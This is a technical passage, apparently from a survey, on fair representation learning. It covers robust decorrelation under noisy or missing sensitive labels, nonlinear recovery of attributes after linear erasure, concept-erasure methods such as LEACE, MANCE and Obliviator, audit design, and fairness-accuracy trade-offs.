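With few labels, the estimated vector b̂ differs from the true b_s by a random error. Suppose the limit binds, so that the chosen score has aᵀb̂ = √ε. Its true inner product, aᵀb_s, is then √ε plus an error that is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The score therefore exceeds the true limit about half the time, and collecting more labels reduces the size of these violations but not their frequency.

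Random label errors can also shrink the measured covariance. If each yes-or-no label flips with probability q, independently of everything else, the covariance of z with the recorded attribute is 1 − 2q times its covariance with the true one. The direction stays the same, but at q = 0.3 the squared covariance falls to 16% of its true value, so a score that seems to meet a tolerance of 0.01 could have a true squared covariance of 0.0625. A designer who knows q can correct for this by multiplying ε by (1 − 2q)². Wang and colleagues cite a similar result by Lamy and colleagues, who showed that tightening the tolerance is enough when there are two groups.

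Label errors that depend on a person's other traits can also rotate the estimated direction. If richer members of a minority tend to hide their race, the people labelled as minority are poorer on average than the minority as a whole, and b̂ tilts toward the income direction.

Wrong sensitive labels increased the parity gap more than missing ones in *FairSplit* (2026), which trained classifiers on CelebA. Without any fairness method, the gap was 52.8 points. The paper's method reduced it to 21.8 points with 10% of the sensitive labels missing and to 28.0 with 30% missing. With 10% of the labels flipped, the gap was 28.3, and with 30% flipped it was 53.1, about the same as without any fairness method.

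### Requiring the limit for every nearby direction

Shah and colleagues protect against a poor estimate with a robust constraint, which requires (aᵀb)² ≤ ε for every vector b within a distance r of the estimate b̂. If the designer is 95% confident that the true direction b_s lies within that distance, they can be at least 95% confident that the score satisfies (aᵀb_s)² ≤ ε.

This is an infinite number of constraints, but the worst b is easy to find. It is b̂ shifted by r along a, or in the opposite direction, so all the constraints together are equivalent to

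|aᵀb̂| + r‖a‖ ≤ √ε

This condition is convex and works in any number of dimensions. Shah and colleagues instead use plane geometry. They prove that some optimal a lies in the plane spanned by b_y and the estimated attribute vector b̂, just as one lies in the plane spanned by b_y and b when b is known. In the plane of b_y and b̂, the possible vectors b fill a disc around b̂.

They first enlarge the disc to a section of a ring. It contains all vectors whose length is within r of ‖b̂‖ and whose angle to b̂ is at most φ, where sin φ = r/‖b̂‖. Among vectors at the same angle, the longest gives the narrowest slab, so only the outer edge matters, which is an arc of radius R = ‖b̂‖ + r.

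They then replace the arc with its two ends and the point where the tangents at those ends meet, which lies at a distance R/cos φ along b̂. These three points form a triangle that contains the arc. Because |aᵀb| is convex in b, its largest value over the triangle is reached at a corner, so three constraints cover the whole arc.

The table shows how much is lost through this caution in the earlier Gaussian example, which had ‖b_y‖ = 0.8, ‖b_s‖ = 0.5 and an angle of 45°. The tolerance is 0.01. The figures use the single formula above and assume that b̂ is correct, which the designer cannot know. Each coordinate of b̂ has a standard error of about 1/√n, which gives r = 2.45/√n in the plane.

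| Labels for s | Radius r | R² for the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction known | 0 | 0.445 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.436 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.416 |
| 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.349 |
| 300 | 0.141 | 0.160 |

The three-constraint version is slightly stricter than necessary. With 1,000 labels, it gives an R² of 0.332 instead of 0.349.

### Why accuracy collapses below a certain number of labels

With 300 labels, the R² is only half of the 0.320 that remains after exact removal of a known direction, because the allowed set no longer contains any vector of length 1. When r is larger than √ε, even a score perpendicular to b̂ could have too large an inner product with the true vector. The designer then has to use a shorter vector, which means adding noise to the score. In the example, r is larger than √ε with fewer than about 600 labels.

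In Shah and colleagues' version, the edges of the slabs for the two ends of the arc cross at a distance √ε/(R sin φ) from the origin. Some vectors of length 1 remain allowed if the edges cross outside the unit circle, but none do if they cross inside it. The threshold is √ε = R sin φ, which requires slightly more labels than the single formula does.

These numbers apply to two dimensions. With 768 coordinates, the ball around b̂ must cover errors in all of them, so r falls below √ε = 0.1 only with about 83,000 labels or more.

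### When uncertainty costs nothing

Let u be the unit vector along b_y, which is the best score without a fairness constraint. If

|uᵀb̂| + r ≤ √ε

then this score meets the limit for every possible b. The designer can leave it unchanged, and the robust guarantee costs no accuracy. Shah and colleagues call this **free fairness**. It occurs when b_y and b̂ are close to perpendicular.

The designer can achieve fairness without losing accuracy only if the unconstrained score is already fair enough. If that score meets the true limit with room to spare, the accuracy loss disappears once the designer has enough labels to confirm this. If the true limit binds, any remaining uncertainty about the sensitive direction reduces accuracy.

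### The synthetic tests

Shah and colleagues tested the robust program on Gaussian data with two inputs, using one covariance matrix for which uncertainty should reduce accuracy and another designed to show fairness without a loss of accuracy. For each number of labels, they ran 1,000 random trials and counted how often the chosen score exceeded the true limit. The robust program never exceeded it, while the plain program, which treats b̂ as correct, did so more often than the alternatives.

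The 2024 version by Shah and colleagues shows the free-fairness case with ε = 0.025 and 200 to 400 labels. The robust program's squared error fell as labels were added, and from about 350 labels its robustness caused no significant loss. The enlarged part of the plot covers average errors from about 0.76 to 0.82, where 1 means the score predicts nothing. The published covariance matrix gives uᵀb_s = 0.05, so the condition above requires r ≤ 0.108. Meeting this bound at 95% confidence takes about 510 labels, which is roughly consistent with the result.

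The violations are harder to explain. With this matrix, the unconstrained score has a squared correlation of 0.0025 with s, a tenth of the tolerance, so the plain program should break the limit in fewer than one trial in 1,000. But the axis on the plot of violations runs to 30%, so the plotted test probably used other settings. This mismatch doesn't affect the argument for the robust program, because when the limit binds, the plain program should break it in about half of all trials.

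### Bootstrap-S

The robust program relies on Gaussian data, and Shah and colleagues consider it hard to solve with many inputs. Their practical method, Bootstrap-S, draws S random subsamples from the labelled people, with replacement. It then trains a model to meet the fairness limit on each subsample and on the full labelled set. Each limit has its own multiplier, which adapts during training.

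A symmetry argument gives a rough estimate of this protection. If the subsamples are as large as the labelled set, their estimates scatter around b̂ about as widely as the true direction does. The true inner product then exceeds all S resampled ones with a probability of about 1/(S + 1). When the limit binds, the share of violations should therefore fall from a half to about a quarter with three subsamples, a sixth with five and 4% with 27. In the synthetic tests, which used 3, 9 and 27 subsamples, violations became rarer as S grew, but the computation took longer.

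On real data, Shah and colleagues trained small neural networks with S = 5 and measured dependence by the χ² divergence. They compared Bootstrap-S with a baseline that used only the ordinary constraint and with an "oracle" that had every true label.

| Dataset | Target | Attribute | Labels available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, 45,222 people | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 100 |
| Insurance, 1,338 people | Medical expenses | Sex | 10 |
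| Crime, 1,112 communities | Violent crime rate | Share of residents of one race | All, with added noise |

The experiments varied the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.5 and averaged each result over 50 random draws of the missing labels or noise. On all three datasets, the baseline could not get below a certain level of unfairness, however small the tolerance. Bootstrap-S reached much lower levels, in most cases close to the oracle's, while keeping fairly high accuracy, though its results varied more than the baseline's. The pattern was the same for demographic parity and equalized odds, and with twice as many labels or half as much noise.

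Bootstrap-S's success on Insurance and Crime is surprising. On Insurance, with five labelled men and five labelled women, the difference between the groups' average predictions has a standard error of 0.63 standard deviations, and resampling the same ten people cannot add information about the other thousand. On Crime, the attribute runs from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the noise varies at least as much as the attribute. Any squared correlation with the noisy attribute is therefore at most half the true one, and all the subsamples share this error because they contain the same noisy labels. Bootstrap-S probably succeeds because six limits are stricter than one, not because the subsamples help locate the true direction. If so, a smaller ε might work as well.

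### Robust optimization for noisy groups

Wang and colleagues address the same problem for classifiers and discrete groups. They measure label noise by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distributions for a noisy group and the true group are within γ of each other, a classifier that meets the fairness limit on the noisy group exceeds it on the true group by at most γ. When the noise leaves each group's size unchanged, γ is at most the share of the true group that is mislabeled. If 10% of a group is mislabeled, its acceptance rate could therefore be off by up to 10 percentage points.

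Their first method requires the fairness limit to hold for every distribution within γ of the noisy group's distribution. This resembles requiring (aᵀb)² ≤ ε for every b near b̂. Their second method uses more information: how often each true group receives each noisy label. A designer can estimate these rates from a small dataset that records both true groups and noisy labels. The method gives each person a probability of belonging to each group and requires the fairness limit to hold under the worst probabilities that fit these rates.

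They tested both methods on Adult, with three racial groups, and on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, grouped by education. They randomly assigned between 10% and 50% of people to a wrong group. As this noise increased, a classifier constrained on the noisy groups increasingly violated the fairness limits for the true groups. Both robust methods met those limits on average at every noise level, but they made more classification errors, especially the first method. With the true groups, enforcing fairness raised the error rate only from 14.5% to 14.6% on Adult and left it at 18.0% on the credit data.

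The bound based on mislabelling does not strictly apply to these tests, because random relabelling changes the sizes of unequal groups. About 85% of people in Adult are White. When 30% of all labels are wrong, only about a third of those labelled Black are Black, so the noisy group can differ from the true one by much more than 30%. The good results on Adult are therefore empirical, and the bound does not guarantee them.

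The method of Wang and colleagues needs an estimate of the noise but makes no Gaussian assumption. Shah and colleagues also cover regression and numeric attributes, but prove their guarantee only for Gaussian data and demographic parity. Bootstrap-S has no guarantee. The robust program needs a value for r, but the published formula for r contains an unspecified constant.

If the labels are guesses, as with the mixture models described earlier, the designer can also ignore the doubtful ones. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, 2024) found on five datasets that enforcing fairness on people with uncertain labels can worsen the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Enforcing it only on people whose attribute the classifier was sure about often worked better than using everyone's true attribute. However, this leaves out people whose sex or race is hard to guess, and they may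 differ from the rest.

### The gap that remains on new data

Removing a direction from a finished representation also depends on an estimate of that direction. He and colleagues derive the size of the gap that remains in new data. The representation has k coordinates, rescaled so that each group has a variance of about 1 in every direction. The true difference between the group means is d, and its estimate from n people, of whom a share p have s = 1, is d̂ = d + ξ. Each coordinate of the error ξ has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)).

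The edit removes everything along d̂. Since d = d̂ − ξ, what remains of d is the part of −ξ that is perpendicular to d̂. The error has k coordinates and the edit removes one dimension, so

remaining squared gap ≈ (k − 1)/(np(1 − p))

The remaining gap does not depend on the size of d, provided d is large compared with the error. The table gives this gap in standard deviations for 768 coordinates, and the AUROC of the best linear score if the groups are Gaussian.

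| People used for fitting | Share with s = 1 | Remaining gap | Highest AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 1.27 | 0.82 |

For a rare attribute, the number of people who have it matters most. A real attacker will do worse than the table suggests, because they also have to estimate the remaining direction from data. On CelebA, He and colleagues fitted the edit on about 93,000 images per run. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on those images and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new ones. The formula gives a ceiling of 0.56 for an attribute that 20% of the people have.

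An organisation that shares a fixed set of embeddings can avoid this error by fitting the edit on that set, but it then needs the attribute for everyone in the set.

### Labels that are missing for a reason

Shah and colleagues assume that labels are missing at random, and acknowledge that their method may behave differently otherwise. Suppose men's scores average 1 and women's average 0, but the women who disclose their sex average 0.8. The labelled data then show a gap of 0.2 instead of 1, however many people the designer labels. As n grows, the robust program's ball around this wrong estimate shrinks until it excludes the true value.

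One synthetic test of Bootstrap-S comes close to this problem. It added noise only to people with extreme values of s, to imitate members of minorities who hide their status in surveys. Bootstrap-S again exceeded the limit much less often than the baseline. But the noise averaged zero, so it did not change the expected covariance between x and s. People who hide their status all err in the same direction, and resampling their answers cannot reveal that error. To detect it, the designer would need reliable labels for a random sample of everyone, including people who did not answer the first time.

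## What nonlinear readers can still recover

A "reader" is any model trained to predict s from z. Even with perfect labels, a covariance limit restricts only what linear readers can recover, and anyone who receives the representation may use a more flexible one.

### Zero correlation without independence

Suppose two groups are equally large and z is a single number. It is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but its variance is 1 in the first group and 9 in the second. The group means are equal, so the covariance of z with s is zero and linear regression learns nothing. Yet values far from zero come mostly from the second group. The two densities are equal where

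e^(−z²/2) = (1/3)·e^(−z²/18)

which gives z² = 2.25 ln 3 = 2.47, or |z| = 1.57. Guessing the second group whenever |z| > 1.57 is right for 88% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 74% overall. No other rule based on z does better.

A representation with more coordinates can reveal much more about the group. If ten independent coordinates each follow this pattern, the sum of their squares identifies the group 99% of the time, even though every linear score has zero covariance with s.

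When s is a yes-or-no attribute, independence requires cov(f(z), s) = 0 for every function f of the representation z. Decorrelation constrains only linear functions. In the example, f(z) = z² has a correlation of 0.40 with s. A designer could add z² as an extra coordinate and constrain that too, but other functions would remain unconstrained. The exception for jointly Gaussian data doesn't apply because s takes only two values.

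### The early evidence from word embeddings

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two sets of word vectors that other researchers had tried to free of gender bias. One method subtracted each neutral word's projection onto a gender direction. The other trained new vectors to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate, which users then dropped.

Gonen and Goldberg labelled words male or female by their projection onto the gender direction in ordinary vectors. They then sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using the labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others.

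| Test | Direction subtracted, before and after | Coordinate dropped, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

Their explanation is that removing one direction hardly changes the distances between words. "Nurse" no longer lies closer to feminine words like "she" than to masculine ones, but it still lies close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

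These results don't measure how much a nonlinear reader can recover after exact linear erasure. The clustering method divides the space with a flat boundary, so a 92.5% match strongly suggests that the two groups of stereotyped words still had different means. The debiasing methods had removed a direction based on pairs like "he" and "she", not the difference between those means, which *LEACE* would have removed.

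### What linear guardedness promises later classifiers

Linear guardedness equalizes the groups' average scores but not their acceptance rates. In the two-variance example, a lender who approves everyone with z above 1.57 approves 6% of the first group and 30% of the second.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) works out when the protection carries over to a later classifier's decisions. Further computation on z cannot add information about s, but it can make existing information easier for a simple reader to use. A guarantee against linear readers of z therefore does not necessarily hold against linear readers of a model's output.

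For yes-or-no decisions, they prove a limit much like the one Olfat and Aswani gave for fair PCA. Suppose the groups are equally large and no linear classifier predicts s correctly more than a fraction ½ + ε of the time. Then any linear classifier's acceptance rates differ by at most 2ε between the groups. In the two-variance example, the best single cutoff predicts the group correctly 62.1% of the time, so ε is 0.121 and the limit is 24 points, equal to the lender's gap. But the limit requires a bound on how accurately linear classifiers can predict s, and zero covariance doesn't provide one.

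Even this protection can fail when there are more than two possible decisions. Suppose a firm uses a representation with two coordinates to assign applicants to four departments. Women cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men around (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no linear model can separate them. The firm scores applicants for the four departments using the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and assigns each applicant to the department with the highest score. Choosing the highest of the four scores is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear. Each cluster goes to its own department, so two departments receive only women and two receive only men.

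Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the online biographies used in the erasure experiments. After linear erasure, linear models guessed gender at most 2 points more accurately than always guessing the larger group. They then trained a classifier solely to reveal gender through the labels it assigned. With 4 to 8 labels, it recovered almost all the gender information. Such a classifier followed by a gender predictor is in effect a small neural network, so the test measures what a nonlinear reader could recover if trained to find gender. In tests with pairs of professions, ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less gender information than classifiers trained to reveal it.

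### Removing means, variances and the remaining signal

A designer can go beyond linear erasure by removing differences between groups in order of complexity. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) does this in three stages.

1. LEACE equalizes the group means.
2. A second projection targets differences in covariance. It subtracts one group's covariance matrix from the other's and removes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. In the one-coordinate example, this would delete z entirely.
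3. A loop of 60 rounds removes what a neural network can still find. The network learns to predict the attribute, and for each example the method computes the change in z that would alter this prediction fastest. It keeps only the part of that change along which nearby unedited representations vary, then moves z by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. The network trains afresh every eight rounds.

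The restriction in the third stage is based on the hypothesis that natural representations fill only a small, curved region of the space, called a manifold. If they do, edits that stay in this region should do less damage to other information.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method on the middle layers of 13 open language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They erased gender from biographies, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from answers, and safety from pairs of responses. To measure damage, they also predicted a property that should survive each erasure: profession, answer preference and helpfulness, respectively.

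The table gives the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe at each stage, averaged over the 13 models. The numbers in brackets are the percentage-point changes in accuracy on the property that should survive. The last column shows the results when this accuracy may drop by up to 5 points.

| Erased concept | Always guessing the larger class | Means removed | Covariance differences also removed | All three stages |
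| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% (0.0) | 56.3% (−0.9) | 56.0% (−0.4) |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% (+0.2) | 68.7% (−1.6) | 53.9% (−1.4) |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% (+0.8) | 62.5% (+0.8) | 51.2% (0.0) |

Equalizing the means left all three concepts readable. For sycophancy, nearly all the remaining signal was in the covariances. On Mistral 7B, the probe's accuracy was 92.0% after LEACE and fell to 55.1%, the same as guessing, after the covariance stage removed two more directions. Gender and safety also needed the nonlinear stage. The damage was small on average, but the covariance stage lowered profession accuracy by 8.7 points on Gemma-3 12B.

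The method also did well on photographs when the information to be preserved had little to do with the erased attribute. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 facial attributes while tracking five others as controls. The full method kept the average loss within 1 point for 39 of the 40 when the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the erased one, but for only 19 when they were the five most correlated.

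The figures in the table's last column are probably too favourable. Avitan and colleagues reported results from the round in which the probe's accuracy on the test set was closest to guessing. With 2,400 test examples, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points, so choosing among 60 rounds pulls the reported leakage toward zero. Choosing the round on separate validation data would avoid this bias.

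The probe also failed to detect information at least once. On Gemma-3 12B, it predicted gender no better than guessing after LEACE, but with 60.6% accuracy after the covariance stage. That stage only projects LEACE's output, so it cannot add information about gender, and the signal must already have been there after LEACE.

The evidence for the manifold hypothesis is weaker than the evidence for the method. Without the restriction to nearby directions, the edits left 6 to 10 points of leakage and often did too much damage. But these edits also had no limit on how far they could move each representation. They subtracted about 29 times each point's component along the chosen direction, so overly large steps could explain the poor results.

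Fitting and applying the full method took about eight minutes per dataset and model, compared with four seconds for LEACE. An organization must also keep the unedited representations, because the method searches them for neighbours when editing new inputs.

### Replacing the squared inner product

Other methods change what the constraint measures. The **Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion** (HSIC) extends the squared cross-covariance from linear functions to a very large class of nonlinear ones. For n people, its usual estimate is

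HSIC = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ

Here Kᵢⱼ is the centred similarity between the representations of people i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the centred similarity between their attributes. If similarity is the ordinary inner product, the formula gives ‖cov(z, s)‖², the quantity in the decorrelation constraint. With a Gaussian similarity, such as e^(−(zᵢ − zⱼ)²/2) for a single coordinate, the population value is zero only if z and s are independent.

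For a yes-or-no attribute, HSIC with inner products for s equals [p(1 − p)]² times the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure used in one version of fair PCA. In the two-variance example, the squared MMD is

1/√3 + 1/√19 − 2/√11 = 0.204

so this constraint would detect the difference that covariance misses.

However, MMD has the same scaling problem. Dividing z by ten lowers the squared MMD to 0.0038 without hiding any information, because the points are then close together relative to the width of the Gaussian. A tolerance is meaningful only if the designer fixes the scale of z or adjusts the Gaussian's width to the data.

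Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that applying linear erasure to many nonlinear functions of z protects against readers that are linear in those functions, but not against readers that apply further nonlinear functions to the result. Their method, Obliviator, instead trains an encoder to reduce the HSIC between its final output and s. The loss also rewards dependence on the original representation and, if available, the task label y. After each round, a second step selects functions of the output that preserve this information and have zero covariance with s.

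Tests of Obliviator covered gender in biographies and race in social media posts. On embeddings from a BERT model trained further for each task, the best competing method left nonlinear probes 12 to 14 points above guessing, while Obliviator brought them close to guessing. When task labels were available, it preserved nearly all accuracy on the social media tasks. Accuracy fell more on biographies, though the loss was mild with embeddings from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model.

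Obliviator did less well in the tests by Avitan and colleagues. When profession accuracy could fall by at most 5 points, it reduced the gender probe to guessing for none of the 13 models, while the three-stage method did so for 12. The results need not conflict, because Akbari and colleagues kept erasing until the probe was near guessing, regardless of the damage. Obliviator can also change the number of coordinates, so engineers cannot always put its output back into the language model.

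A small nonzero kernel measure gives a weaker guarantee than a measure of zero. *Kernel-based Equalized Odds* (Ni and Huo, 2025) shows that when y is independent of s, its version of MMD equals the largest parity gap among a class of smooth predictors. In the two-variance example, with the Gaussian similarity scaled as the theorem requires, that gap is 23 points. But the rule |z| > 1.57 selects 12% of one group and 60% of the other, a gap of 48 points. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because the rule's sharp cutoff makes it non-smooth.

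To target equalized odds, Ni and Huo reweight one group to match the other's mix of labels before comparing the two. Their measure can still be zero when equalized odds fails, because differences for y = 0 and y = 1 can cancel. Suppose half of each group has each label. In one group, z = −1 when y = 0 and z = 1 when y = 1, and in the other group the values are reversed. Both groups have the same distribution of z, so the measure is zero, but anyone who knows y and z can tell the groups apart. The paper contains no experiments.

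The **characteristic-function distance** offers another way to compare whole distributions. The characteristic function of z is

φ(t) = E[e^(i⟨t, z⟩)]

where i is the imaginary unit. For each vector t, it records the average cosine and sine of ⟨t, z⟩. Two distributions are identical exactly when their characteristic functions agree at every t. In the two-variance example, the values at t = 1 are 0.61 and 0.01. If t follows a standard normal distribution, the average squared difference is 0.204, the same as the squared MMD, because the two measures coincide for matching choices of t and similarity.

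Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) use this distance as a training penalty in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*. They push each group's representations toward a standard normal distribution instead of comparing the groups with each other. This also fixes the scale, so the network cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking z. The penalty needs a random sample of vectors t, and the number required grows rapidly with the number of coordinates in z. When they compared representations with one, two and three coordinates, the penalties worked more easily with fewer coordinates.

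Their version that takes less compute only pushes each coordinate's mean μ toward 0 and variance σ² toward 1 within each group, using the penalty ½(σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²). This would detect the two-variance example but can miss differences in how coordinates vary together. If two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 in one group and −0.9 in the other, and every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, the penalty is zero but the product of the two coordinates still reveals a lot about the group.

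| Measure | Readers that a value of zero rules out | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared cross-covariance | Linear | One pass through the data |
| Means and variances of coordinates | Linear in the coordinates and their squares | One pass through the data |
| HSIC or MMD with a Gaussian similarity | All | Comparing every pair of people, unless approximated |
| Characteristic-function distance | All | Many vectors t when z has many coordinates |

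On the Adult census data, both penalties from Sinigaglia and colleagues gave 85.0% accuracy in predicting income. A deep network recovered gender with 56.6% accuracy under the full penalty and 57.5% under the one that takes less computation, compared with 50% for guessing. Three competing methods based on adversarial training had similar income accuracy, but simpler classifiers recovered gender from their representations with 67% to 72% accuracy, and deeper networks with 75% to 85%.

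### Which audits count as evidence

A linear probe scored on the data used to fit the erasure provides no evidence that z hides s, because LEACE guarantees that the best linear fit on those data is a constant.

Scoring the probe on new people is necessary, but it is not enough if the probe and the eraser were fitted to the same people. Avitan and colleagues fitted both to the same 7,200 biographies. For the 5,376 coordinates of Gemma-3 27B, He and colleagues' formula gives a remaining gap of about 1.7 standard deviations between the group means after LEACE, enough for an AUROC of 0.89, though the approximation is rough with so many coordinates. A probe trained on those 7,200 people cannot learn this gap, because LEACE has removed it from their representations, but someone with labels for other people could train a probe that does. A stronger audit uses one set of people to fit the eraser,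 another to train the probes and a third to score them.

The probes should include several nonlinear types, all trained from scratch on the edited representation. Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy among their nonlinear probes, which is the right summary because an attacker can also choose the best probe. Larger networks can be weaker probes. In audits by Sinigaglia and colleagues, networks with 128 or 256 units per layer did worse than networks with 64. An auditor should also check that each probe can recover s from the unedited representation and can find a weak nonlinear signal deliberately added to the edited one.

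A successful probe shows how unfair a later classifier could be. With two groups of equal size, a probe with accuracy a selects the groups at rates that differ by 2a − 1. The 74% accuracy in the two-variance example therefore corresponds to the 48-point gap found above. A failed probe doesn't set an upper limit on the gap, because a better probe might succeed.

Sampling error also limits how small a leak an audit can detect. A sample of 2,400 people gives a 2-point margin of error, and reducing that to half a point takes about 38,000 people.

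## When the attribute is associated with the task

Suppose 60% of one group repay their loans and 30% of another do. Any representation that predicts repayment then also contains information about group membership, so removing all information about the group removes some of the information that predicts repayment. A better method cannot fix this, because the conflict comes from the difference in repayment rates.

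### The errors that parity forces

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of each group with y = 1). For the loans, the sum is at least 0.3.

Suppose the lender approves a share r of each group. In the first group 60% repay, so at least |0.6 − r| of its members get the wrong decision, even if the lender can foresee every default. In the second group 30% repay, so at least |r − 0.3| get the wrong decision. These two bounds add up to 0.3 if r lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and to more otherwise. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 15% or higher.

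The floor gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size, so overall accuracy may not reveal it. If the second group makes up 10% of applicants, a lender with perfect foresight could approve 60% of each group. Then 3% of all decisions would be wrong, all of them in the second group, whose error rate would be 30%.

The proof uses only averages, so it also applies to decorrelation. If z has zero covariance with s, every linear score has the same average in both groups, and its mean absolute errors in the two groups also add up to at least 0.3. A nonlinear model's errors can add up to less, since decorrelation doesn't force its group averages to be equal.

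Approximate parity lowers the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates to the gap in base rates minus the gap in acceptance rates. If the lender may approve one group 10 percentage points more often than the other, the error rates must add up to at least 0.2.

Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on the Adult census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. They used an adversary to try to recover gender from the last hidden layer.

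| Weight on the adversary | Acceptance gap | Sum of error rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 points | 0.275 |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 0.295 |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 0.360 |

These results are consistent with the theorem but hardly test it, because the unconstrained network's error was already above 0.197, the minimum under exact parity. The jump in error at the end also came with almost no gain in fairness, so it probably reflects the adversarial training more than any unavoidable trade-off.

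Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024) found much smaller losses in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*. They divided the feature space of three datasets into 256 cells and computed the most accurate classifier that met a given pair of fairness conditions. They then moved people between cells at random, with probabilities chosen to give both groups the same distribution of features. This usually lowered accuracy by about 2 points or less, and by at most 6. But the baseline classifier had already lost accuracy by meeting the fairness conditions, so the figures don't show how much decorrelation would lower the accuracy of an unconstrained one. Full decorrelation was not achieved on any of the three datasets when the conditions were equal accuracy in both groups and equalized odds.

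### When the association may disappear

The lost accuracy matters less if the association exists only in the training data. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) divides an input into features caused by the true condition and features caused by the attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. The paper calls the data unbiased if skin colour adds nothing to the prediction once the lesion is known. The data can be biased because the groups have different rates of disease, because the disease looks different in each group, or because doctors label the groups differently.

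They call a fair representation effective if it removes information about s that an ordinary model would have used, and harmless if it keeps everything useful for the task. It cannot be both when the training and test data follow the same distribution, because it is effective only if the attribute's features help to predict y in the training data, and harmless only if those features don't help in the test data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) restates this result for image analysis.

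Jones and colleagues then compared adversarial removal with ordinary training on eleven combinations of medical image dataset and attribute. When training and test data matched, removal never clearly helped either group. Next they planted a bias in the training data and tested on data without it. Removal helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the disease looked different in the two groups and the images revealed the attribute strongly. When the images revealed it only weakly, removal made predictions worse for both groups. A designer who decorrelates to gain accuracy is therefore relying on the association vanishing in use, and even then accuracy often doesn't improve. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial biases may not resemble real ones.

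### Two sources of covariance

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He and colleagues separate what z reveals about s through the task from what it reveals in other ways. In their main example, a hospital shares image embeddings so that others can train models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute is whether the X-ray shows a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. Doctors treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a good guess about the tube. He and colleagues call this **imputation**, and they call whatever the embedding reveals beyond the diagnosis **conditional leakage**.

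Let q be the share of people with y = 1, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares with s = 1 among people with y = 1 and y = 0. The mean representations for the two labels are μ₁ and μ₀, and the cross-covariances of z with s within each label are c₁ and c₀. Then

cov(z, s) = (1 − q)c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The terms with c₀ and c₁ come from differences between people who have the same task label. The last term comes from the difference between the two labels, and it is large when their mean representations are very different and y is strongly associated with s.

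Suppose the loan applicants are split equally between two groups and the representation contains only the outcome, so z = y. Then c₀ and c₁ are both zero, so there is no conditional leakage. The last term is 0.075, and all of the covariance comes from the association between group and outcome.

### Why both kinds of decorrelation cannot hold

Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares with y = 1 in the groups s = 1 and s = 0, and let β = π₁ − π₀. Take any linear score that is uncorrelated with s within each task label. Its average is then g₁ for everyone with y = 1 and g₀ for everyone with y = 0, whichever group they belong to. The average over a whole group is

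g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀)

with that group's own π. The averages of the two groups therefore differ by β(g₁ − g₀). Overall decorrelation requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score's average no longer distinguishes the two task labels.

In the loan example, β is 0.3. If a decorrelated score puts repayers one point above defaulters in both groups, it must put the first group 0.3 points below the second among people with the same outcome.

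The result applies to every eraser. SPLINCE preserves the covariance between z and y, so when β is not zero it must leave some covariance between z and s within a task label. Making z fully independent of s doesn't help either, because He and colleagues prove the same conflict for nonlinear scores.

Conditional leakage can persist even when y and s are unrelated. In the earlier example, z alone gives no information about the group, but z and y together identify it.

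### Predicting the cost in advance

The forced shift between groups also determines who is worse off under overall decorrelation. The task AUROC compares every positive case with every negative one. For the loans, the shift lowers the scores of repayers from the first group relative to defaulters from the second, which makes these pairs harder to rank correctly. Pairs of a repayer from the second group and a defaulter from the first become easier to rank, but there are fewer of them.

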